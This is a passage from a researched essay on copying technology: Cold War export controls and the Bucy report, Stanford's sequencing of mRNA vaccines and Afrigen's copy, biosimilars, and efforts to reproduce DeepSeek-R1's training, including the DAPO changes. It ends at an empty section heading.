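A government that wants to stay ahead of a military rival can restrict sales of finished goods, the machines that make them, or the knowledge of how to make them. In 1949 the United States passed its first peacetime export control law and joined its allies in a committee called CoCom to coordinate restrictions on trade with Communist countries. The restrictions loosened during the détente of the early 1970s. The allies even let companies sell the Soviet Union major car and semiconductor factories, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*.

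The Pentagon asked a panel of advisers which exports it most needed to control. The panel answered in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). People usually call it the Bucy report, after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chip maker Texas Instruments.

Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as transistors and chips. All four concluded that the United States most needed to protect its design and manufacturing know-how, or "the detail of how to do things". This covers both process knowledge and the knowledge a firm needs to design its next product. The panel found that the critical know-how was in design and development for jet engines and in manufacturing for semiconductors. The airframe and instrument subcommittees stressed "corporate memory", the experience of whole organisations.

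### Seventeen ways to transfer technology

The panel ranked 17 ways technology passes from one country to another and rated how well each worked in the four industries. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest.

| Place in the ranking | Ways of transferring technology | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Turnkey factories; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact | High in all four industries |
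| 5–12 | Training; processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents; consulting; licences with some know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits | In between, often differing by industry |
| 13–17 | Licences without know-how; products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits | Low in all four industries |

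The order follows how much the seller helps. Unlike a buyer who has only the product, a buyer with an active seller can ask a specific question, try out the answer and ask another, usually for several years.

Licences appear in three places because the word covers very different deals. A bare patent licence gives a firm permission to make something it may already know how to make, while a licence with extensive teaching also provides people who can explain what is going wrong.

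The panel added that even active teaching works well only if the buyer has a clear goal, enough money, competent people and a supporting industry. It thought the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these. China's engine industry, which had just licensed the Spey, was short of experienced people.

The panel found that reverse engineering is "rarely an effective technique" for discovering current design and manufacturing technology. A product reflects what its maker knew while designing it, and the maker may have improved the process since then.

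### Keystone equipment

Some products are dangerous to sell because they make other products. The panel used the term "keystone" equipment for a machine that completes a production line and lets a factory use the line fully. Suppose a factory needs ten machines to make a missile part and already has nine, all of them general-purpose. Once it buys the tenth, the keystone, it can make the part in quantity, even if it doesn't understand how the seller designed the machine and learns little from it about the rest of the process.

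The CIA described a likely example in a 1982 report on Soviet acquisitions, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). In the 1970s the Soviet Union legally bought American machines for grinding small, very precise ball bearings. Missile guidance instruments depend on such bearings, and the CIA thought a few machines would have been enough to supply Soviet missile designers.

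The CIA also thought that Soviet factories could probably have made good enough bearings on their own grinders, but that they would have taken longer and rejected an abnormally high share. If, for example, 2 in every 100 bearings from a Soviet grinder passed inspection, compared with 80 from an American one, a factory would have to grind 40 times as many on the Soviet machine to get the same number of good ones.

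The example also shows a limit of export controls. Other countries sold similar but slower grinders, so an American ban alone might only have delayed the purchase. Today an EUV machine comes close to the panel's idea of keystone equipment, although a chip factory needs many other specialised machines.

### The rule for products and know-how

The panel's rule was to judge each finished product by its "intrinsic utility", meaning what it enables the user to do. The panel says that officials can base the decision "solely" on this, then almost immediately calls it the primary consideration. Either way, it counts for more than the buyer's promise about how he will use the product.

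The panel distrusted such promises because many products have both civilian and military uses. A buyer can use a large computer to design weapons even after promising to use it for something else. Some sellers of large computers had to keep staff on site and submit detailed monthly accounts of how the customer used the machine. But the panel doubted that sellers enforced these conditions rigorously, because they would be reporting their own customers.

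The Bucy report called for tight control of know-how because nobody can take it back. A seller who refuses to supply spare parts for an engine still can't make the buyer's engineers forget how to build one, and those engineers can use what they have learned to develop the next engine. So the panel did not want controls on know-how to rely on promises about how it would be used.

To apply the rule, officials would ask five questions about each export:

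1. Does the product have significant military uses because of what it can do?
2. Does it provide a critical ability to manufacture military products?
3. Is the seller actively helping to transfer technology?
4. Is the technology in a form that is useful for design or manufacturing?
5. Is the technology changing quickly?

The last question reflects the panel's aim to preserve a lead for some years. The panel expected most know-how to spread eventually. If a buyer was making steady progress along the same path as the United States, officials would compare what the buyer would gain from the sale with what it would soon achieve anyway. They would refuse to sell the key parts of a breakthrough that put the United States on a new path.

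The panel also meant the rule to save officials' time. The export office received more than 200 licence requests a day, including 20 to 25 for Communist countries, and dealt with only about 35 per cent of those within three weeks. The panel thought officials gave product sales as much scrutiny as deals that taught the buyer something. It wanted them to approve most commercial product sales quickly and accepted that some useful technology would get through.

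### The Export Administration Act of 1979

According to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, Congress explicitly endorsed the panel's recommendations in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Overly's *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (1985) gives the legal definition of technology as the information and know-how that can be used to design, make, use or reconstruct goods, "but not the goods themselves". Bucy had made the same distinction, arguing that a product is the result of technology but is not technology.

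The definition included computer software, which is harder to classify as either know-how or a product. A program contains instructions, but a customer can also use it as a finished product without knowing how its programmers wrote it. American officials faced a similar difficulty decades later when they wrote a rule on exporting AI model weights.

The regulations defined the export of know-how broadly. *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information* (Cinquegrana and Shepherd, 1984) explains that an engineer could export technical data by talking to a foreign visitor or letting him look at equipment. A firm might even need a licence to explain how to make a product that it could sell without one, because the method might also be useful for making weapons. Published information was generally exempt.

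Congress adopted the panel's distinction but not its proposal to control know-how more strictly and most products less. The Act still authorised controls on both goods and technology. It required the Defense Department to list the militarily critical technologies, but by 1984 the department had published only the list's table of contents. Cinquegrana and Shepherd, who worked at the Justice Department, wrote that the West was still mainly controlling goods. In 1987 the National Academies counted 240 entries on the 128-page American list of controlled civilian products.

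### How strong the panel's evidence was

The panel called its ranking "obviously arbitrary" and warned readers not to treat it as rigorously quantitative. It had no count of how many reverse-engineering attempts had succeeded. It relied mostly on its members' judgement, and found the close agreement among the four subcommittees especially significant.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the subcommittees had similar members. Company executives chaired all four, and about three quarters of the members came from manufacturers such as Boeing, General Electric, Intel and Hewlett-Packard. These firms stood to benefit from the panel's recommendations, which would have helped them sell more products with less paperwork while keeping their know-how away from competitors.

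The firms' interests conflicted, though. The panel found that in three of the four industries, some companies were selling know-how their competitors considered proprietary, in return for cash or exclusive access to a Communist market. Tighter controls would have stopped some of those deals. The panel's members also had more practical experience than most officials of how hard it is to move production to a new factory.

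The panel's argument from reverse engineering to its rule for products has a bigger weakness. The panel reasoned that officials need to consider only what a product can do, because a product rarely reveals how its maker produced it. But someone copying the product doesn't need the maker's process if he can develop his own, as Soviet factories did for the Tu-4. So officials also need to know how much time and money having the product would save him.

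The panel conceded that products give copiers "direction" by showing which approaches have worked, but considered this a small help. In some cases, direction may be quite valuable. Suppose a laboratory has four plausible designs for a device, only one of which works, and testing each takes 100 engineer-years. Testing them one at a time in random order until one works takes 250 engineer-years on average. A sample that shows which design to choose reduces this to 100. If learning to manufacture the device then takes another 2,000 engineer-years, the sample has saved less than 7 per cent of the total. If it takes only 50, the sample has saved half.

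### What Soviet engineers got from products

The CIA's 1982 report counted finished products as technology, along with know-how and keystone equipment. One of its best examples of how a product can be useful is the Ryad, a family of large computers that the Soviet Union and its allies had been developing since 1969. They modelled its architecture on the IBM 360 and 370. The CIA judged that following a proven design eliminated many of the risks and saved considerable time and labour. The panel had this kind of direction in mind, but the CIA valued it much more highly.

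Because the new machines were compatible with IBM's, their users could also run IBM programs, which the CIA expected Soviet agents to go on collecting. The panel's rule leaves out this further benefit of copying IBM. But copying did not solve the problems Soviet factories had making computers. The copiers also started about five years behind, since IBM had announced the 360 in 1964.

Other examples in the CIA's report are less clear. It says the Soviet SA-7, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, contains many features of the American Redeye, and that the Il-76 transport aircraft resembles the American C-141 but isn't an identical copy. Engineers who need an aircraft for the same job may reach a similar shape independently, so the resemblance doesn't show how much the Soviet designers took from the C-141.

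Much of the report supports the panel's emphasis on manufacturing. Over about ten years, the Soviet Union obtained hundreds of pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The CIA estimated that this equipment and know-how, if combined, could supply all the high-quality microelectronics the Soviet military needed. The agency didn't show that Soviet factories had achieved this.

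The Kama truck plant is a clearer case. The Soviet Union built it over about seven years with more than $1.5 billion of American and West European production equipment and technology, and the Soviet army later used its trucks in Afghanistan. The plant could keep producing trucks, whereas buying them would have given the army a fixed number. The CIA also reported that since the mid-1970s Soviet and East European intelligence services had put more emphasis on manufacturing technology, as well as weapons technology.

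Much of the CIA's information came from a Soviet intelligence officer code-named Farewell, who gave the French details of what the Soviet Union wanted from the West and what it had paid. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* treats these papers with caution, because Soviet officials may have exaggerated their successes to their superiors. The officials estimated that the two ministries that gained the most saved research worth $800 million between 1976 and 1980. The figure can't settle the dispute over products and know-how, because it combines the savings from documents and samples.

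### The National Academies' study

In 1987 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the whole system of controls. The panel, whose members had seen classified intelligence, found reverse engineering "generally unproductive for many types of items", such as dense semiconductor chips, because making a copy often depends more on the factory and its suppliers than on anything visible in the device.

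Their best evidence came from American companies with factories abroad. Even with the original equipment and full process details, a foreign subsidiary needed great care and considerable time to make the same product successfully in quantity. A Soviet factory with only a few stolen units would have had a much harder time. The National Academies concluded that losing a few units of most products was unlikely to matter much to the military balance.

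The Bucy report made an exception for products with only military uses. Taking apart a sample radar, for instance, might help an enemy find a way to jam it, even if he could never build one or had no intention of copying it.

The study found that the Soviet Union was about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and did not appear to be catching up. This fits the view that samples teach little about manufacturing. But the Soviet Union had also acquired machines and documents, so the lag could equally suggest that know-how was less useful to it than Bucy's panel had feared. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* suggests that relying on outdated Western equipment, particularly in computing, may also have helped keep the Soviet Union behind.

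The study agreed with Bucy's panel that controls should concentrate on manufacturing equipment and the know-how that goes with it. It found that most of the benefit came from controlling a fairly narrow range of items, including equipment for making advanced chips, automated machinery for special metals and composites, very fast computers, extremely precise test instruments and some aircraft components. All of these are goods, so a government following the study would still have had to control some products. Most of them would also have failed Bucy's test, because of either what they could do or what they could make.

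### The case for controlling products too

Others wanted to control many more products. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, a 1984 magazine article from the Air & Space Forces Association, called reverse engineering the most productive and booming industry in the Soviet Union. But it used the term for the whole Soviet effort to acquire Western technology, including thousands of agents. An agent who steals a blueprint hasn't worked anything out from a product, so his success is weak evidence that Bucy's panel was wrong.

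*A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes a better argument. It claims that the Soviet military could turn a new technology into a working weapon in half the time the American military needed. So if a Western company began selling an advanced component to civilian customers, Soviet forces might be using it before Western forces were. The Soviet Union could benefit without copying the component, as long as it could keep buying it.

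This is an objection to how Bucy's panel expected to apply its rule, more than to the rule itself. An official who judges a component by what it can do could block its export on these grounds. The panel assumed few commercial products would raise this problem. The Heritage Foundation thought many would, partly because Western companies were bringing out new technology faster than Western armies could adopt it.

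A smuggling case from 1983 shows how hard it can be to separate products from manufacturing. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, tried to send seven VAX computers to the Soviet Union through companies in South Africa and West Germany. The VAX was an ordinary commercial product in American offices, but the National Academies explain that Soviet engineers wanted the machines to design chips. It could have been an important production tool in a Soviet chip laboratory. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

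The Reagan administration widened the controls on both technology and finished products. Richard Perle, the official who argued most strongly for this, told Congress in 1983 that every new Soviet weapon was being produced with at least some help from Western technology, equipment or expertise. The National Academies' panel, however, found that intelligence agencies could only rarely say with confidence that Western technology with civilian uses had contributed substantially to a Soviet military development.

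The Soviet Union seems to have sought both products and know-how. Before 1990, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), its intelligence services and those of its allies collected finished products, keystone equipment, blueprints and technical data. These may have been more useful together. For example, an engineer with a stolen blueprint and a sample could use the sample to check that he had read the blueprint correctly, and might learn from the blueprint which of the sample's dimensions mattered.

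## An mRNA vaccine remade from its published sequence

The most important part of an mRNA vaccine is a message written in four chemical letters. Someone who reads every letter correctly has the same message as the maker, just as someone who downloads a model's weights has the same numbers as the developer. By contrast, an engineer can never copy a turbine blade's shape exactly, because his measurements always contain small errors.

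Messenger RNA (mRNA) is a molecule that cells use as instructions for building a protein. The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccines contain mRNA for the spike, a protein on the surface of the coronavirus. After an injection, some of the patient's cells make spikes for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognise them.

Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, but nobody could work out from it exactly which mRNA message the companies had written. A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids, and mRNA can spell most of them in several ways. The spike protein has 1,273 amino acids, with about three spellings for each, so roughly 3^1273 different messages (a number with more than 600 digits) would produce it. Cells may make much more of the protein from some messages than from others. The companies had also changed the protein. The UC Santa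 Cruz Genomics Institute (2021) lined up the vaccine sequences with the genome and found that both vaccines replace the same two amino acids.

### Reading the leftover drops

By early 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) had made Pfizer's sequence public, but Moderna's was still unavailable. Researchers at Stanford University read both vaccines' sequences from the drops left in vials after the last injection. Clinics would otherwise have thrown these drops away, and The Independent reports that the researchers asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to keep them. On 23 March they posted the sequences on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

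*Assemblies of putative SARS-CoV2-spike-encoding mRNA sequences* (Jeong, McCoy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team broke the mRNA into fragments, used a machine to read 78 letters from each end of a fragment, and joined the pieces into one long sequence with software.

The team could check its result for Pfizer's vaccine against the public sequence. The part it had assembled matched perfectly, but the method had not recovered the tail at the end of the mRNA, which should be 100 copies of the letter A interrupted by ten other letters. The Moderna sequence could have similar gaps, but the team had nothing to compare it with.

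The method also can't detect chemical changes to the letters. Both vaccines use an altered form of one letter, which makes the immune system less likely to react against the mRNA itself, and the machine reads the altered letter as the ordinary one. Someone copying the vaccines could learn about the altered letter from other published research, but not from Stanford's sequence.

The researchers also looked for double-stranded RNA, an impurity that can provoke a strong immune reaction. More than 99.99 per cent of the fragments they could classify came from the intended strand. They warned that they needed other tests to confirm that this reflected the vaccine's purity. Even a confirmed figure would give a copier only a target, without showing how Moderna prevented or removed the impurity.

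Two of the researchers, Andrew Fire and Massa Shoura, denied reverse engineering the vaccine, according to Futurism's *Make It Free*. By Curtis and colleagues' definition, they had reverse engineered one component of it, but their objection makes sense for the vaccine as a whole. In April they revised their note to clarify that the sequence "is not a recipe to produce vaccine".

### Making a first batch in Cape Town

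On 21 June 2021, WHO announced a programme to spread mRNA technology to poorer countries, with Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, at its centre. WHO runs it with the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates licences to make medicines for those countries.

Afrigen had expected an experienced manufacturer to teach it. *Our project, your problem?* (Herder, Benavides and Habibi, 2024), which draws on interviews with 35 people in and around the programme, reports that the original budget of Afrigen's partners assumed this. But Moderna and Pfizer did not respond to WHO's requests for help, according to Fortune (2022). Afrigen's head, Petro Terblanche, told Herder and colleagues that the mRNA companies "didn't even want to talk". So Afrigen used the Moderna sequence that Stanford had published, according to BusinessDay. A laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand used public information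 to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that serves as the template for the mRNA.

The sequence covered only a small part of the work:

| Part of the work | What the vial and public documents contained | What Afrigen had to work out or obtain |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Most of Moderna's sequence | A complete design and a pure DNA template |
| Formulation | The names of the ingredients | Their proportions and how to combine them |
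| Scale-up | Very little | Equipment, medical-grade materials and a process that works in larger volumes |
| Quality tests | Some properties of a good dose | Which tests to run on each batch, and the pass marks |
| Regulatory evidence | Results for Moderna's vaccine | Results for its own vaccine |

Formulation looked like the hardest of these at first. Unprotected mRNA breaks down quickly and doesn't enter cells easily, so manufacturers enclose it in tiny fat particles called lipid nanoparticles. In February 2022, Health Policy Watch reported that Afrigen still needed help with the lipid proportions and some of its operating procedures.

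Afrigen overcame this difficulty largely by buying equipment. A Canadian firm, Precision NanoSystems, sold it a machine for putting mRNA into the particles. The firm also offers a lipid mix whose composition it keeps secret, so a customer who uses both can make the particles without knowing everything the supplier knows. Caryn Fenner, Afrigen's scientific director, had heard a lot of scepticism about this step and afterwards wondered why there had been so much. For larger volumes, Afrigen chose a different machine because it was simpler and cheaper to run, which better suited the programme's partners in poorer countries.

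Accounts differ on how long this took. Daily Maverick's *Has South Africa made Moderna's vaccine?* gives two months, while Herder and colleagues say Afrigen had its candidate, called AfriVac 2121, within six months. The six months seem to be counted from Afrigen's selection, and the two months may cover only the laboratory work. The batches were tiny. Doctors Without Borders' *WHO announces that six African countries will receive tech* describes them as microlitre scale, and a standard adult dose of Moderna's original vaccine was 500 microlitres.

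It was also unclear how closely Afrigen's vaccine copied Moderna's. Terblanche told Daily Maverick that the aim was to replicate Moderna's vaccine, but she told Health Policy Watch, "We are innovating from a sequence." The second description seems more accurate, because Afrigen copied the mRNA sequence but developed its own way of making and packaging the mRNA. It therefore could not assume that the finished vaccine would behave like Moderna's.

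The Express Tribune's *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine* said the candidate would be the first to be based on a widely used vaccine without its developer's help or approval. Moderna gave neither, but the US government's Vaccine Research Center, which had designed the vaccine with Moderna, later helped. It signed an agreement with Afrigen in March 2022, shared what it knew about making and purifying the plasmid, and trained Afrigen's scientists at its own site. Afrigen had made its first laboratory batches before then, so the centre helped only with later work.

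### Four years of scaling up

A laboratory batch only has to work once, but for human trials Afrigen had to follow good manufacturing practice, the rules that require a manufacturer to control and document every step and show that each batch meets its standards. The obstacles, according to the Medicines Patent Pool (2023), were long waits for equipment and disposable parts, too few raw materials of the right grade, and little technical support from suppliers in South Africa. A complete description of Moderna's process would not have solved most of these problems. Similarly, Soviet engineers could measure the B-29's aluminium, but their mills could not roll it.

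Afrigen also needed evidence that its vaccine was safe and worked at least as well as the originals. The programme gave the animal tests to a laboratory in Marseille that had experience infecting vaccinated hamsters with the coronavirus. It planned to give groups of hamsters the Afrigen, Moderna or Pfizer vaccine and then expose them to the virus. Marie-Paule Kieny, who chairs the Medicines Patent Pool's board, told Herder and colleagues that nobody would believe Afrigen if it said the vaccines were equivalent, but people would believe an independent laboratory. A company in India did the toxicology. Afrigen arranged for a South African university to learn the hamster method so that later tests could be done closer to home.

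The early forecasts were too optimistic. In 2022 Daily Maverick warned that the regulatory steps could take three years without Moderna's cooperation. UN News' *Boost for developing nations as mRNA technology hub moves* (2023) expected human testing in early 2024. Cullinan's *Failure was Never an Option* (2026) reports that South Africa's regulator did not certify Afrigen's factory until May 2026. The certificate lets Afrigen make products for Phase I and II trials, the early human trials that come before the large ones regulators usually need to approve a vaccine.

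Afrigen needed about six months to make a laboratory batch, then more than four years to get a factory certified to make trial doses. It does not have an approved vaccine. Afrigen (2026), which announces the certificate, mentions no human trial of AfriVac 2121, and neither does the list of achievements in WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme*. According to WPXI's 2026 news report *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production*, a planned cholera vaccine would be only the second made from start to finish in Africa, after one for yellow fever.

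In 2020 Moderna injected its first volunteer only about two months after the virus's genome was published. Afrigen started with better information, because it had the sequence of a vaccine that already worked. But Moderna had been working on mRNA for about ten years and had a factory that could make trial doses.

The comparison overstates how much Moderna's experience helped, because Moderna also had far more money and was working when governments were desperate for a vaccine. Donors had promised the African programme $117 million by the time of Herder and colleagues' study, and $89 million had arrived. Demand for Covid-19 vaccines had also fallen, so Afrigen had less reason to finish AfriVac 2121 and more reason to use its new skills on other diseases. For example, CEPI, an international fund for vaccines against epidemics, announced $6.2 million to take an Afrigen vaccine against Rift Valley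 fever, a mosquito-borne disease, through its first human trials (*South Africa's Afrigen to develop human mRNA Rift Valley fever vaccine*, 2025).

### Teaching the process to others

Afrigen was supposed to pass on what it learned. WHO says that in September 2024 Biovac, another South African company, became the first to receive the complete technology, and that three more partners received technology that year.

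WHO had run a similar programme for influenza vaccines. Martin Friede, who coordinates its vaccine research, recalled that it had easily found retired experts to teach, but they grew tired of travelling the world to explain the same process at each factory. This gave WHO the idea of a central site where everyone could learn. mRNA vaccine technology was so new that there can't have been many retired experts, which made the existing manufacturers' refusal more serious.

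The new programme did not always put learners in direct contact with the people who had done the work. Afrigen gave most partners a three-day course, but the Medicines Patent Pool visited their factories and passed on the documents. Amin Khan of Afrigen, who had more than 30 years in the industry, objected that a team teaching a process has to belong to the factory where it runs. His complaint fits the Spey engine, whose British advisers never entered the Chinese production facilities. Afrigen also stood to gain the work and the money for it, as Terblanche recognised when she worried about seeming to want control.

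The programme's second phase, from 2026 to 2030, aims to establish lasting mRNA production in at least ten low- and middle-income countries (Medicines Patent Pool, 2025). Cullinan points out that their products will probably cost more than those of the large companies, so governments will have to be willing to buy them. If the factories get no orders, countries could lose the skill even after learning the process.

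### Copies of biological medicines

For decades, regulators have dealt with the difference between copying a molecule's design and copying the medicine. A chemist can learn everything that matters about a simple drug such as aspirin by analysing a tablet. GaBI Online's *Secrecy is an obstacle to the use of biosimilars in the US* explains that any of several simple processes will then produce an acceptable generic, so the copier doesn't need to know the original process.

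Biological medicines, or biologics, are usually much larger molecules that manufacturers produce in living cells. An antibody's gene, for example, determines the order of its amino acids, but the cells also fold the protein and attach sugars to it, and the pattern of sugars can depend on the temperature of the tank or the nutrients in it. Two companies with the same gene may therefore make slightly different medicines. For the same reason, a company that moves its own approved antibody to a larger tank has to show regulators that the product hasn't changed in a way that matters to patients.

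Because a copy of a biologic may differ slightly from the original, regulators call it a biosimilar, not a generic. In 2010 the US Congress created a faster route for approving biosimilars, but the FDA did not approve the first one until March 2015. It was a version of filgrastim, which helps cancer patients recover white blood cells. Price and Rai (2015), in *Are Trade Secrets Delaying Biosimilars?*, blamed secret manufacturing methods for much of the lack of competition.

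*Manufacturing Barriers to Biologics Competition and Innovation* (Price and Rai, 2016) argues, in Weires's (2019) summary, that small changes in the process can unpredictably alter the structure of a biologic, and that small changes in structure can unpredictably alter its effects on the body, including immune reactions. A copier who doesn't know the process therefore has to search for one that gives nearly the same molecule, and then prove that any remaining differences are harmless. The Incidental Economist's *Scientific barriers to entry of biosimilars* puts the cost of reverse engineering a modern biologic at 100 times that of a simple drug. A company can keep its manufacturing method secret indefinitely, even after its patents expire.

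Price and Rai want the government to reward companies for publishing the manufacturing details they submit to regulators. They argue that companies have already written down much of their tacit knowledge in these files. The files would probably save competitors a lot of searching, but Price and Rai may be expecting too much of them. The National Academies found that even a company's own foreign factories, given full process details, were slow to get a product right. A file also can't include what the manufacturer never noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank.

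*The Case for Disclosure of Biologics Manufacturing Information* (2019) found that competition was still far from producing the price drops of 80 to 90 per cent that generics bring, and attributed this to many causes. Weires argued that secrecy was becoming less important, because better laboratory methods let a copier detect small differences between molecules and adjust the process until they disappear.

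Later events give her some support. Copies of Humira, an antibody for arthritis and other diseases, went on sale in Europe in 2018 but reached American patients only in 2023, because their makers had settled patent disputes by agreeing to wait. These companies already knew how to manufacture the drug, so secrecy can't explain the five-year difference. Secrecy may have delayed the copies in both places, though, and it may have stopped other companies from trying. Those companies would be hard to count, because a firm that gives up on a biosimilar early may never announce that it tried.

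## DeepSeek-R1, released without its data or training code

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Anyone can download them, and the MIT licence lets people change the model and sell products based on it. But DeepSeek didn't publish the model's training data or training code.

R1 attracted a lot of attention because it was about as good at mathematics as o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems for American high-school students, and that o1 scored 79.2. OpenAI had not published o1's weights or training recipe.

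### What the files contain

The files contain the architecture, tokenizer and weights that a copier needs to run the model. The architecture is the layout of the calculation. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, because the architecture divides much of the model into parts called experts and selects a few at a time.

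An inspector can give R1 any question, record every intermediate number in the calculation, change one weight and run the question again. None of this damages the model, whereas the engineer copying a pivot pin had to use up a whole pin to measure its carbon content. But the inspector could trace every multiplication behind a wrong answer and still not know what caused the mistake.

Running the model also takes expensive equipment. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported in *Open-R1: Update #1* that R1 fitted on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors but could handle only eight requests at a time, compared with 32 requests on 32 processors. DeepSeek considered publishing all of its own software for running its models efficiently but "identified several challenges", according to a statement quoted in the online discussion *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*

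### The method in the January paper

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then trained this model with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, a program scored the attempts, and training adjusted the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics problems, the program compared the final answer with the correct one. DeepSeek avoided using a second AI model as the judge because training might then have favoured answers that the judge overrated.

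DeepSeek's algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question. It calculates the advantage of an answer as:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the answer's reward, *m* is the average reward in the group, and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose the model gives 16 answers and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then *m* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

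This produced a model called R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore made R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems.
3. It had the resulting model answer many questions, kept the good answers, added other material such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the mixture.
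4. It applied reinforcement learning again, with a wider range of tasks.

A copier would struggle to work out this sequence from the weights. The paper also has a section on unsuccessful attempts, which normally leave no trace in a finished artifact. But it omits many details. For example, it names two GRPO settings without giving their values. One limits how far an update can shift a probability, and the other penalises drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

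### What Open-R1 found missing

About a week after the release, Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing data and training code. *Open-R1: a fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1* asks how DeepSeek selected and prepared its reasoning data, which training settings work best, whether these change with the type and size of the model, and how to trade off data against computing power.

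Elie Bakouch, one of the engineers, complained in TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) that DeepSeek had not released intermediate models either, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. A copier could use them, like half-finished parts from a production line, to check one stage at a time.

The paper also left out part of the test regime. DeepSeek had R1 answer each test question between 4 and 64 times and averaged the results, but it didn't specify the number for each test. Hugging Face chose its own numbers, which it lists on the project's page, *Open R1*. DeepSeek later published the ones it uses:

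| Test | Answers per question, Hugging Face | Answers per question, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 64 | 64 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 4 | 16 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 64 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 16 | 8 |

Using fewer answers makes the score noisier but doesn't change the expected score. Hugging Face thought this noise probably explained the small differences between its results and DeepSeek's. But one of the smaller models DeepSeek released alongside R1 scored 63.0 on AIME in Hugging Face's test and 70.0 in DeepSeek's. If both tests used 64 answers, chance should rarely move either score by more than about two points, so something else in the testing probably differed.

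Other groups soon reproduced the basic effect on a small scale. Within two weeks of R1's release, one had done so for less than $30, using a model with three billion weights. Open-R1 advanced more slowly. By May 2025 it had completed the first of its three steps, training a small model on R1's answers. It had not yet finished rebuilding R1-Zero's reinforcement learning or shown that it could take a base model through all the training stages.

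### Four changes that closed the gap

Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, got further with the reinforcement learning in *DAPO*. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights released by the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek had scored 47 on AIME 2024 by applying its method to the same model. The researchers' plain version of GRPO scored only 30.

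The team then made four changes, which raised the score to 50. One of them, a new treatment of long answers, had two parts and so takes up two rows of this table:

| Version, with each change added to the ones above | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that the software cut off | 36 |
| Let probabilities rise faster | 38 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 |
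| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Use only questions with mixed results | 50 |

The software cut off long answers at a maximum length and treated them as failures, even if the reasoning was sound. The team first tried ignoring these answers, then added a penalty that grows with length. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens, the new maximum. Since a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 after the penalty.

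The second change was to the limit on how far a round of training can shift a token's probability, which is usually 20 per cent in either direction. Under that limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to 1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training then mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write, and its 16 answers to a question soon become nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 28 per cent. Because the increases compound, a token whose probability rose by the maximum every time would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 16 rounds instead of 22.

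The third change corrected how GRPO averages. Plain GRPO gives every answer the same weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore does little to discourage long stretches of gibberish or reinforce good long reasoning. The team gave every token the same weight instead. The score rose by only one point, but training became more stable.

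The largest gain came from leaving out questions that the model got right or wrong all 16 times. In both cases every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. These questions become more common as the model improves. If it solves a problem 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all 16 answers are right is 44 per cent. The team therefore kept generating answers until it had a full batch of questions with mixed results.

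These gains are less exact than the table makes them look. Each change came on top of the earlier ones, so a different order might have given different gains. The test also has only 30 problems, so chance alone could move a score by a point or two, even though the team averaged 32 attempts at each problem.

Unlike DeepSeek, the team released its training code and data, a set of 17,000 mathematics problems. A program that checks answers can easily misjudge one such as 11 − 2√6, because there are many ways to write that answer. So the team had a language model rewrite the question to ask for the sum of 11, 2 and 6, and the program only had to check for 19.

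### What DeepSeek disclosed in Nature

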